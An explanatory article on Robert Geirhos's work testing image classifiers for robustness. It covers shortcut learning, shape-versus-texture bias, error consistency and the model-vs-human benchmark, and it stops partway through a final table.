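# Robert Geirhos's influence on how vision models are tested for robustness

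## Shortcuts in image recognition and why ordinary test sets miss them

Robert Geirhos is a researcher in computer vision, the study of programs that interpret images. Much of his work compares these programs with people by having both name the object in the same pictures, which are often blurred or noisy. The comparisons relate to robustness, which is whether a model that does well on familiar kinds of images still does well when the images change. He wrote his doctoral thesis, *To err is human?* (2022), at the University of Tübingen in Germany and then joined Google DeepMind, at first in Toronto. *Vision's LLM Moment* (2026), a talk announcement, lists him at the company's Zürich office, working on video models.

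### Classifiers and how researchers test them

An image classifier takes an image and returns a label, such as "dog" or "truck". Nearly all modern classifiers are deep neural networks, which consist of layers of simple arithmetic units with millions of adjustable numbers. In training, an automatic procedure gradually changes these numbers until the network gives the right labels for a set of example images. The standard source of examples has been ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs from 2009. Its best-known version has 1,000 narrow categories, including more than a hundred dog breeds.

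Two network designs come up repeatedly. A convolutional network slides small filters across the whole image, so it responds to a pattern the same way wherever the pattern appears. A vision transformer, whose architecture came from language models, cuts the image into patches and relates every patch to every other.

For some years, a higher ImageNet score counted as progress in computer vision, as Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen, Geirhos and Claudio Michaelis recall in *Shortcuts* (2020), an essay for the online magazine The Gradient. Researchers get such a score by splitting their labelled images at random, training a model on one part and testing it on the other. The test images are new to the model, but they come from the same distribution as the training images, with similar cameras, backgrounds and poses. This is called an i.i.d. test, because the samples are independent and identically distributed.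 An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses images that differ systematically from the training images but still have a correct answer. If nearly all the cows in the training set stood on grass, a cow on a beach would be an OOD test image.

### What counts as a shortcut

A trained classifier is a decision rule for getting from pixels to a label. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) sorted these rules into four nested groups. The widest group contains all possible rules, most of them useless. The second contains the training solutions, which label the training images correctly. Some of these overfit, meaning that they fit the quirks of the training images and fail on new ones. The rest also pass an i.i.d. test and form the third group, the i.i.d. test solutions. The innermost group is the intended solution, which also works on OOD tests. A shortcut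 is a rule that works on i.i.d. tests but fails on OOD tests where the intended rule would succeed.

It follows that an i.i.d. test can catch overfitting but cannot catch a shortcut, however many images it contains.

The paper's demonstration uses drawings of stars and moons on a canvas of 200 by 200 pixels. The training set had 2,000 of each, with every star in the top right or bottom left quarter and every moon in the top left or bottom right. The network was small, with three fully connected layers, so each pixel had its own connections and position was as usable a cue as any other. It labelled all the training images correctly and did well on new images laid out in the same way. On 1,000 stars and 1,000 moons at random positions, its accuracy fell to 51.0%, where guessing gives 50%. A rule based on location would also score about 50%, since a star at a random position falls in a "star"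 quarter half the time.

Nothing in the training images marked shape as a better cue than location, since both sorted the images perfectly. People would choose shape because they have a strong prior preference for it. Counting white pixels, a cruder rule, would also separate the drawings because the moons are smaller than the stars. The table shows how five possible rules would perform, with OOD tests in the last two columns.

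| Rule | Training images | i.i.d. test | Random positions | Random sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Star" whenever any pixel is white | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Memory of the individual training images | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| Location | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| Number of white pixels | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Shape | passes | passes | passes | passes |

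The experiment's second network, which was convolutional, scored 100% both in training and at random positions. Geirhos and colleagues point out that its design rules out the location shortcut because it applies the same filters everywhere and discards position in a final averaging step. But the result does not show that the network used shape, since counting white pixels would also have scored 100%. An OOD test exposes only the shortcuts that fail on its images, which is a good reason to use more than one test.

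### A pneumonia classifier that recognised hospitals

Stars and moons are a toy example, and the best-documented real case in the 2020 paper comes from medicine. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained convolutional networks on chest X-rays from two American institutions, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random scan with pneumonia above a random scan without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model reached 0.931 on new scans from the same two institutions, but 0.815 on scans from a hospital network in Indiana.

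Much of the gap came from differences between the hospitals' patients. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the scans had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. Ranking the scans by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861 for predicting pneumonia. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital from the image, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai scans. A metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image helped, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

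Showing that a network can identify the hospital does not prove that the pneumonia classifier did, but a further experiment comes much closer to proving it. The researchers assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each institution. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied only how the cases were divided between the two institutions. With an even split, the AUC was 0.739 on the i.i.d. test, which used data from the training institutions, and 0.732 on data from Indiana. With nearly all the cases at Mount Sinai, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the i.i.d. test but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

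Geirhos and colleagues overstate the case slightly when they write that the model managed "without learning much about pneumonia at all". The jointly trained network still scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within the NIH alone, where identifying the hospital is no help. Other confounders may account for part of this, since Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used different scanners and had different rates of pneumonia, but the Indiana score is hard to explain unless the network had learned to detect some sign of the disease itself.

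### When to credit a model with an ability

Both cases raise the question of what a high score entitles anyone to say about a model. The 2020 paper answers with a rule: never credit a model with a high-level ability, such as recognising objects, if shortcut learning is an adequate explanation of the result. The authors call it "Morgan's Canon for machine learning", after the psychologist Lloyd Morgan, who in 1903 warned against explaining animal behaviour by higher mental processes where lower ones would do. They offer an animal example of their own. Rats in an Oxford laboratory seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences of colour, which was odd, because rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint. (The paper's source for this is a personal communication, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence.)

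The stars and moons example shows why the rule is sound. Classifying by either shape or location would have produced a perfect i.i.d. score, so the score gave no reason to prefer the shape explanation. Only images on which shape and location give different answers could provide one, which supports the paper's call for routine OOD testing. But the rule applies only when the shortcut is an adequate explanation. Hospital identity adequately explains an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled scans, but not above-chance scores within a single hospital. Someone who applied the rule by reflex would miss what the pneumonia classifier had learned.

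### People and models at the same task

If the intended rule is the one people use, researchers need to measure how well people recognize altered images, under conditions that allow a fair comparison with models. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017) describes a procedure that the later laboratory studies share. The observer sits in a dark room with their head on a chin rest. A small square appears for 300 milliseconds to fix the gaze, then the image for 200 milliseconds, then a patch of random noise for another 200. The observer then has 1,500 milliseconds to click on one of 16 icons. Five show animals (dog, cat, bird, elephant and bear), five show vehicles (car, truck, boat, bicycle and airplane) and six show household objects (knife, bottle, oven, clock, chair and keyboard).

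The experiments use 16 everyday categories because people naturally say "dog" and not "German shepherd". To convert a network's output from ImageNet's 1,000 labels, the researchers add up the probabilities of all the labels that belong to each category and take the category with the largest sum as the network's answer. Random guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time. The networks in these studies process an image in a single forward pass, while the brain has many feedback connections. The short exposure and the noise mask are meant to limit that feedback as far as a behavioural experiment can. The researchers acknowledge that neuroscientists dispute whether fast recognition runs without feedback.

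Only three to six students took part in each of the early experiments, but most completed more than a thousand trials per experiment. The measurements are therefore precise for a few young adults with normal eyesight but show little about how people vary. The photographs came from ImageNet's training set, so the ready-made networks had already trained on the undistorted originals, which if anything gave them an advantage.

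### Training on one distortion does not protect against another

With this method, the 2017 study found that noise reduced networks' accuracy much more than people's. On clean images, VGG-16, a widely used convolutional network, was more accurate than people, with 89.9% correct compared to 80.5%. A modest amount of random noise reduced the network's accuracy to 44.0% and people's to 75.1%.

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) extended the comparison to twelve kinds of distortion and 82,880 human trials. People and three ImageNet networks did about equally well on changes of colour. People were more robust to all the other distortions, slightly so for reduced contrast and by a wide margin for noise, blur and rotation. When the noise was strong, one of the networks, ResNet-152, answered "bottle" for almost every image, while people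 still spread their answers over the 16 categories.

In the second half of the study, the researchers tried to fix the problem by training on noisy images. They trained new copies of the ResNet-50 network, each on a single distortion. Each copy easily beat people on the distortion it had trained on, but the benefit hardly carried over to others. For example, salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise shifts the brightness of every pixel by a random amount. The two look much alike to a person, yet a network trained on either one performed close to chance on the other. Networks trained on eight distortions at once did well on all eight, but they scored 11 to 14% on the kind of noise left out of their training, while a network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

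The taxonomy of shortcuts explains this. Adding a distortion to the training set turns an OOD test on that distortion into an i.i.d. test, and networks are good at i.i.d. tests. The network does improve on that distortion, but its higher score is not evidence that it can handle noise in general. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that nobody can train on every possible distortion, because there is no end to them.

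*Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) reports that later models trained on much larger datasets, of at least 14 million images, came near human robustness in an aggregate over 17 out-of-distribution image sets, and two models surpassed it. None came close to people on blurred images. The amount of data mattered more than the type of model, which surprised Geirhos, according to the University of Tübingen's *Do machines see like humans?* (2022). The 2018 result is best read as a finding about networks trained on ImageNet alone.

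### The order of the works, and who did them

The tests appeared between 2018 and 2025. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019) followed the 2018 study. It set shape against texture in cue-conflict images, such as a cat with elephant skin, tested 97 observers in the same kind of laboratory, and introduced the training set Stylized-ImageNet. The shortcut paper appeared in 2020, as did a paper with Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann on error consistency, which measures whether two observers fail on the same images. *Partial Success in Closing the Gap Between Human and Machine Vision* (2021) introduced the benchmark model-vs-human. In 2023 Geirhos and 41 others published a Google paper on a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters. LAION-C, an OOD benchmark for models trained on web images, followed in 2025, with Fanfei Li as first author.

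All 27 entries on Geirhos's page in ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers (*Geirhos, Robert*), have co-authors. The entries date from 2018 to 2026, and some are workshop versions of the same paper. Wichmann, who studies human vision, and Matthias Bethge, who works on computational vision and neuroscience, jointly supervised his doctorate. Wieland Brendel co-authored the texture and shortcut papers, as well as *Partial Success* and LAION-C. Geirhos thanked these three above all when he received a European prize for his doctoral research, according to the University of Tübingen's *Tübingen alumnus Robert Geirhos receives 2023 ELLIS PhD Award* (2023).

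According to the papers' contribution statements, Wichmann and Geirhos together had the idea of comparing people with networks for the 2018 study, and Jonas Rauber trained the networks on distorted images. Geirhos and Michaelis started the shortcut paper and Geirhos led it, but Jacobsen ran the experiment with the stars and moons.

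## Measuring shape bias and training models to use shape

In the stars and moons experiment, placing the shapes at random positions made it possible to tell whether a model classified them by shape or by location. A cue-conflict image does the same for shape and texture. For the cat with elephant skin, the label "cat" indicates that the model used shape, and "elephant" indicates that it used texture.

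Before using cue-conflict images, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* tested people and networks on simpler images, including black silhouettes and line drawings of an object's edges. People did much better than the networks. But the networks had trained only on photographs, so they might have failed because these images were unfamiliar rather than because texture was missing. Cue-conflict images look more like photographs.

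### The cue-conflict test, step by step

The researchers collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of the 16 categories used in the laboratory studies, and 48 images of textures, three for each category. The animal textures are patches of skin or fur. A bottle has no distinctive surface, so its texture is a picture of many bottles side by side. The researchers replaced any image that any of the four networks in the first experiment mislabeled.

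They then merged objects with textures by style transfer. This method adjusts an image's pixels until the responses of a trained network's deeper layers resemble those for the object photograph, which preserves the layout, and the correlations between its filters' responses resemble those for the texture image. These correlations record which patterns occur together but not where. The researchers made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape class with a texture class, 1,280 in all. The analysis leaves out the 80 images in which the two classes are the same, because their shape and texture don't conflict.

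A model labels each image, and its 1,000 ImageNet outputs are converted to the 16 categories. Answers that match neither the shape nor the texture are discarded. The score is the share of the remaining answers that match the shape:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

For example, a ResNet-50 trained in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2020) gave the shape class for 11.7% of the images and the texture class for 48.4%. Its shape bias is 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4), or 19.5%. The other 39.9% of its answers do not affect the score.

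In the original experiment, ten people had an average shape bias of 95.9%. The four networks scored 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16).

### Stylized-ImageNet

One explanation for these scores is that networks can do well on ImageNet by relying on texture. To test this, the researchers built Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which each image's texture is replaced by the style of a painting chosen at random from 79,434. The painting's style gives no clue to the object, so a network has to rely on something else. The researchers used a different, faster style-transfer method from the one used for the cue-conflict images, so that a network could not do well on the cue-conflict test merely by learning one method's quirks.

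A test with BagNets, which can only combine evidence from small patches, suggests that the replacement worked. A BagNet limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet images, but for only 10.0% of stylized images when it was trained and tested on those. The same measure of accuracy for an unrestricted ResNet-50 fell only from 92.9% to 79.0%.

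Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. The network's design had not changed, so the texture bias came from the training data. Hermann and colleagues reached the same conclusion after training networks on large letters made of small copies of another letter. The networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones.

The effects on accuracy and robustness depended on the mixture of images. The table gives accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images and error on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet test images altered by 15 kinds of corruption.

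| Training of ResNet-50 | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 76.1% | 76.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet only | 60.2% | 77.3 |
| Both together | 74.6% | 69.3 |
| Both together, then ImageNet again | 76.7% | 73.8 |

Joint training reduced the error for 13 of the 15 corruptions. Training on stylized images alone helped with noise but made three of the four kinds of blur worse, with the error for defocus blur rising from 74.7 to 88.8. The researchers suggest that paintings contain too much fine detail and that the network had come to rely on sharp edges. On the distortions from their earlier laboratory studies, the network trained only on stylized images did better than the ordinary one on almost all except blur. But on the ImageNet-C average it was no more robust than the ordinary network, despite its shape bias of 81%. This result fits poorly with the claim in the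 paper's title that "increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness".

### Does shape bias cause robustness?

The reasoning behind the title is that noise, rain and snow easily disturb a texture but leave the object's shape fairly intact. However, stylization both makes texture useless as a cue and shows the network a much wider range of appearances, and either effect could explain the gain in robustness.

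Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated the effect of shape bias from robustness itself. They trained small networks on 20 ImageNet classes, adding a different kind of altered image to the ordinary photographs each time. The additions included edge maps, which keep an object's contours but remove its texture, and equal blends of a photograph and a stylized edge map. All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on clean images. The table shows their answers to 100 cue-conflict images, the shape bias calculated from those answers, and their average accuracy under the ImageNet-C corruptions.

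| Added training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Blend of photographs and stylized edge maps | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

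Adding edge maps more than tripled the network's shape bias but made it slightly less robust. The blend gave the best robustness, with a lower shape bias than any other addition. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles produces the robustness and that shape bias is a by-product. They count shape answers instead of using the ratio. Their conclusion holds on either measure, but some comparisons change. For example, edge maps score higher than stylized photographs on the count (46 to 34) but lower on the ratio (75% to 94%). The test was small, with a hundred images from five categories, but the researchers found the same pattern when they trained on 200 classes and used larger networks.

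A network can also acquire a shape bias without stylized images. Standard training cuts a random crop out of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, which may show only an animal's fur. Hermann and colleagues used larger crops and added colour distortion, blur and noise. With stronger settings and longer training, the shape bias of ResNet-50 rose from 19.5% to 62.2%. Accuracy on hand-drawn sketches rose from 22.4% to 30.5%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. Sketch accuracy had already reached 30.9% when the shape bias was 48.7%, so the last 13.5 points of shape bias did not improve it.

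The fall in ImageNet accuracy fits a wider pattern. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) compared 48 ResNet-50 models that differed only in their training. Models with a higher shape bias had lower accuracy on i.i.d. tests, with no significant outliers. When adversarially trained models were excluded, a higher shape bias correlated with better results only on sketches, cartoons and similar renditions, and the correlation was moderate. Shape bias did not predict robustness to corruptions. These results rule out using the shape-bias score by itself to predict how a model will generalise, though shape bias may still help in combination with other properties.

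A high shape bias is not enough to make a model robust to distortions. The clearest counterexample comes from adversarial training, which means training on images with tiny pixel changes chosen to make the network give a wrong answer. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested five ResNet-50 models with increasing amounts of adversarial training. Shape bias rose with each increase, to a level above that of nearly all other models in the study. But models with more adversarial training performed worse on random distortions, and turning the image by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50%.

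The most favourable recent evidence for a link comes from a training regime modelled on infant vision. Newborns see blurred, low-contrast images with little colour. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) used decades of measurements to degrade training images in the same way. They then lifted the limits gradually, so that a full training run corresponded to 25 years of life. On a dataset of 1.5 million images, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 0.34. Three versions of the regime gave 0.70, 0.83 and 0.90, and the mildest also raised accuracy from 63.0% to 65.0%. On a smaller dataset, the strongest version reached a shape bias of 0.94.

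The middle version was also more robust. It was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network under severe noise, blur and weather effects, and it withstood adversarial attacks better. When the researchers applied the three limits separately, the limit on contrast contributed most to both shape bias and robustness. It gave a shape bias of 0.73, compared with 0.41 for blur alone. Lu and colleagues attribute the robustness to the use of shape. Their results fit that explanation, but they also fit Mummadi and colleagues' explanation, because the regime exposes the network to more varied images. The experiment does establish that one kind of training can increase both shape bias and robustness, with little or no loss of accuracy.

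### What the score conceals

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) and *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) both criticize the test but call it the de facto standard.

The simplest problem with the shape bias score is that it is a ratio, so it doesn't show how often a model recognises either cue. Kim and colleagues imagine one model that gives the shape class for 8% of images and the texture class for 2%, and another that gives them for 80% and 20%. Both have a shape bias of 80% (8/10 and 80/100), although the first recognises neither cue in 90% of images. A rising score can mean that a model recognises more shapes or only that it recognises fewer textures. When Kim and colleagues progressively reduced the numerical precision of ResNets, accuracy on ImageNet fell and shape bias rose.

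Publishing the shares of shape and texture answers next to the ratio would solve this. Hermann and colleagues published both, and their figures show a real gain, with shape answers rising from 11.7% to 38.3% of all images while texture answers fell from 48.4% to 23.3%.

Restricting answers to the test's own categories also affects the result. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", leaving out rabbits changes its answer to "cat". Kim and colleagues found that convolutional networks named the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21% when all 1,000 labels counted. With the restricted labels, the figures were 20% and 30%. Based on those averages, restricting the labels would by itself raise the shape bias from 16% to 40%.

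Kim and colleagues tested whether people can see both cues. They asked 88 participants to identify either the shape or the texture in a series of images, and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On cue-conflict images, kappa was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. This complicates one of the control experiments in the original 2019 paper, in which people still showed a substantial shape bias after being told to ignore shape and click on the texture. Geirhos and colleagues inferred that people find shape very hard to ignore, but the participants may have been unable to tell what many of the textures were.

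Kim and colleagues' replacement, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 images from 20 categories. Ten categories are easy to recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten by texture, such as strawberries, and the images present each cue in a pure form. Human agreement was 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. The score for each cue is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct label among all 1,000 labels, so an image scores 1 if the correct label ranks first and 1/2 if it ranks second. The two scores measure sensitivity to shape and texture separately, and researchers can still calculate a ratio from them.

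By this measure, adversarial training has no significant effect on the balance between shape and texture, and it does not increase sensitivity to either. If that is right, the high shape bias of adversarially trained models is partly a product of the old test, and these models are a weaker counterexample than they seem. But Kim and colleagues validated the new test partly by checking that its results matched their expectations, including the expectation that adversarial training would favour neither cue. The new test also differs from the old one because it measures how well a model recognises each cue without interference from the other, not which cue decides the answer when they disagree.

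A model with a high shape-bias score can also recognize shapes poorly in other settings. Lu and colleagues tested models on scenes whose parts are arranged to form the outline of an object. An ordinary ResNet-50 named the hidden shape in 8.7% of the images. A ResNet-50 trained on stylized images named it in only 14.3%, despite its high shape bias. A model trained with the strongest version of the infant-vision regime reached 36.2%.

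### Removing a cue instead of setting it against another

Burgert and colleagues raise three objections to the original experiment's design. The texture images also contain colour and parts of shapes, such as the contours of individual bottles. Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, which strengthens the texture signal. Participants answered by clicking on icons that show each object's outline, which may have biased them towards shape.

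Their alternative is to weaken one cue at a time and measure how much accuracy remains. They showed 800 images from the 16 categories to 20 people and a range of models. They cut each image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt global shape, and used a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape too. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy with texture suppressed and 83% with global shape disrupted, but only 28% with local shape disrupted. People kept 98%, 97% and 76% respectively. A ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62% with local shape disrupted, which means much of the ordinary model's weakness came from its training.

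Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. However, the 80% figure needs some care because, by their own measurements, the filter left roughly half of the fine detail in place, so it weakened texture without removing it. They also acknowledge that shuffling creates artificial edges between the pieces.

Geirhos and his co-authors do not appear to have published a direct reply to either critique, but the 2019 paper provides a basis for one. Its claim was that networks use local textures instead of *global* shapes, and its definition of texture includes small repeated shapes, as in the picture of many bottles. Some of what Burgert and colleagues call local shape therefore counts as texture under that definition. The original claim would also predict that a network keeps most of its accuracy, here 83%,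 after the pieces of an image are shuffled.

The two methods also measure different things. Removing a cue tests whether a model can manage without it. A photograph of a cat contains several cues that are each enough to identify it, so removing one may barely affect performance, even if the model would follow that cue when it conflicted with another. People performed almost as well when global shape was disrupted, but that doesn't show that they ignore it.

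The original paper's evidence against the three objections varies in strength. Its neutral instructions, which told participants that there was "no right or wrong answer", count against the objection that people were nudged towards shape. Instructions to choose the shape produced almost the same results, which suggests that people were already using shape by default. But all these experiments used the same icons, so the objection about the icons stands. To address the objection about the background, a further control with 32 participants filled an object's silhouette with the texture of another class and left the surroundings white. People still favoured shape, but the networks' texture bias became less pronounced, which suggests that the textured background had accounted for part of it. However, the authors warn that shape and texture are harder to separate in these images.

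## Comparing a model's errors with people's

The cue-conflict test covers one kind of image and one pair of cues. Comparing which images a model and people get wrong is a broader test of whether they recognise objects in the same way. Suppose a person and a network each name 90% of a set of blurred photographs correctly, but the network fails mostly on images the person finds easy. They are equally accurate but probably rely on different features. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced a score for this comparison, called error consistency, in *Beyond accuracy*. They drew on David Green, a hearing researcher who argued in 1964 that a theory of perception should predict the response to each stimulus, not only the average response.

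### How error consistency works

The score uses only whether each answer is right or wrong. Two observers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. Accurate observers agree on most images simply because both are usually right, so the score corrects for chance:

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare two people's answers to the same questionnaire, can also compare a model's errors with a person's. It measures agreement beyond chance. Chance agreement is how often two observers with the same accuracies would agree if their errors were unrelated, and it equals the product of the two accuracies plus the product of the two error rates. A score of 1 means the observers fail on exactly the same images, and 0 means their errors overlap no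 more than expected by chance.

For example, suppose two observers are each 95% correct on 1,000 images, so each makes 50 errors, and they share 15 of those errors. Each then has 35 errors that the other avoids, so they disagree on 70 images and agree on 93%. Chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%. The score is (0.93 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.26. It is much lower than the raw agreement because most of that agreement comes from both observers being good at the task.

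In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) interpret the score as a rate of copying. When two observers are equally accurate, it equals the share of outcomes that one would have to copy from the other, with the rest independent, to produce the same overlap. The observers in the example behave as if one had copied about a quarter of the other's successes and failures.

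A high error consistency score does not prove that two observers work in the same way. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann illustrate this with Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting algorithms that always produce the same output by different steps. But if two equally accurate observers have a score near zero, they are unlikely to share a strategy.

The first scores between networks and people were close to zero. On cue-conflict images, where the shape class counts as the correct answer, people scored an average of 0.331 with one another. ResNet-50 scored 0.068 with people, and AlexNet, a much weaker network from 2012, scored 0.080. The researchers also tested CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections whose developers had called it the best current model of the part of the primate brain that recognises objects. It scored 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50. Errors were more alike among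 the 16 standard networks in the study than among people.

### The model-vs-human benchmark

Researchers could not apply the score to the twelve distortions from the 2018 laboratory study, because different people had seen different images. In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues repeated those experiments for the benchmark model-vs-human, showing everyone the same images. They added five more sets: sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, cue-conflict images and stylized photographs. The 17 sets contain 85,120 trials from 90 people. The software leaves out the easiest version of each distortion, which is often the undistorted image, and any version on which people averaged below 20% accuracy. It then averages the scores, weighting the 17 sets equally.

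The researchers tested 52 models, which differed in design, training method and number of training images. The table shows a selection. CLIP learned from web images and their captions, while Noisy Student learned largely from labels supplied by another network.

| Model | Training images | OOD accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.3 million | 43.4% | 0.165 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
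| BiT-M (ResNet-101) | 14 million | 67.2% | 0.252 |
| SWSL (ResNeXt-101) | 940 million | 69.8% | 0.237 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| ViT-L | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.206 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |

The gap in accuracy between models and people was closing, mainly because of larger training sets. The best models matched or beat people on most of the image sets, though people might do better with more time to look. Self-supervised training, in which a network learns from images without labels, made almost no difference among networks trained on similarly altered images.

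More training data usually narrowed the gap in errors but did not close it. A large dataset was not enough on its own, since Noisy Student had the highest accuracy in the study but made errors no more like people's than AlexNet did. To find out why CLIP did better, the researchers relabelled ImageNet with CLIP's answers and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels, which brought no real improvement. A version of CLIP built on ResNet-50 instead of a vision transformer also did poorly on the distorted images. The researchers found that CLIP's result depended on its training method and design together.

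They also proposed that different networks fail on the same images because they learn the same shortcuts from the same training data. If so, changing the data should alter a network's errors more than changing its design. On edge drawings, ResNet-50 scored 0.68 with VGG-16, a different design trained on the same photographs, but only 0.10 with a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet. The difference was in the same direction on the other four sets they checked, though small on silhouettes (0.71 and 0.67).

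### Why accuracy predicted human-like errors on only five sets

On sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred images, more accurate models made more human-like errors, and accuracy predicted this error consistency almost perfectly. On the other twelve sets, which include noise, rotation and changes of contrast, the errors of more accurate models were no more like people's.

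People were more robust than the models on the five sets, but the best models had overtaken them on the twelve. This can affect error consistency, which depends partly on how closely the model's accuracy matches the person's. A model that is always right agrees with a person exactly when the person is right, so if the person is correct on 72% of images, observed agreement is 72%. Chance agreement is also 72%, so the score is 0, whatever the person's errors look like.

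The same arithmetic limits models that are very good but not perfect. A model more accurate than this person is most human-like when every image it gets wrong is one the person also gets wrong. Even then, its score can be no higher than 0.78 at 80% accuracy, 0.44 at 90% and 0.05 at 99%. The highest possible score therefore rises as a model's accuracy approaches the person's and falls as its accuracy increases beyond that.

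This property of the score may explain some of the split between the five sets and the twelve, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. With Noisy Student's average accuracy of 83%, the limit for the same person would be about 0.69, and the model scored 0.169. The averages hide larger mismatches on individual sets, but the gap between the limit and the score is large.

### ViT-22B, Imagen and vision-language models

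Researchers then used the benchmark to describe much larger models. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) presented ViT-22B, which Google trained on about 4 billion images. The paper reports records on all of the benchmark's measures, but they came from three versions of the model, each taking images at a different resolution. The 224 by 224 pixel version had the best OOD accuracy, and the 560 by 560 version had the highest error consistency. The 384 by 384 version had a shape bias of 87%, compared with 20 to 30% for most models.

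Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, tested models built to generate images rather than label them. The most successful was Imagen, which turns a written description into a picture by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. To classify an image, they added noise to it and had Imagen restore it 16 times, each time with a prompt that named a different category, such as "A bad photo of a dog". They then chose the category whose restored images came closest to the original. The method is far too slow for practical use, but Imagen reached a shape bias of 99%, an OOD accuracy of 71% and an error consistency of 0.31, the highest of any model at the time.

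A paper at the 2025 ICLR conference applied the shape-bias test to vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, and found that the wording of the prompt could shift the result. Similarly, Jaini and colleagues measured a shape bias of 80% for CLIP when they described each category with one prompt, but 57% when they averaged over 80 prompts. Because the shape bias of such a model depends on the prompt, a published score needs to state both the model and the prompt.

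Geirhos co-wrote all three papers, but there is evidence from elsewhere that other groups adopted his tests. Brain-Score, a public ranking of vision models by their resemblance to the brain, includes error consistency and uses the human data from model-vs-human. Klein and colleagues also list a study by Ollikka and colleagues, who compared people with networks on objects in unusual poses, and one by Parthasarathy and colleagues on models trained on video. Neither Geirhos nor his former supervisors co-wrote either study.

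### Blurred images and the case of Imagen

A discriminative model learns only to tell categories apart, whereas a generative model such as Imagen learns what images look like. Some theories hold that people see by means of an internal generative model, and Imagen's human-like errors appeared to support them. But Jaini and colleagues suggested that training on noisy images had led Imagen to ignore fine detail, and they warned that the models they compared also differed in size, training data and input resolution.

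The resolution mattered a great deal. Imagen's classifier shrinks each image from 224 by 224 pixels to 64 by 64 before classifying it, which removes fine detail. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) removed fine detail from the test images for an ordinary discriminative model, an open-source version of CLIP, without retraining it. In one condition they shrank each image to 64 by 64 and enlarged it again, and in another they applied a slight blur (a Gaussian filter with a width of 2.5 pixels).

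| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 0.43 | 96% | 72% |
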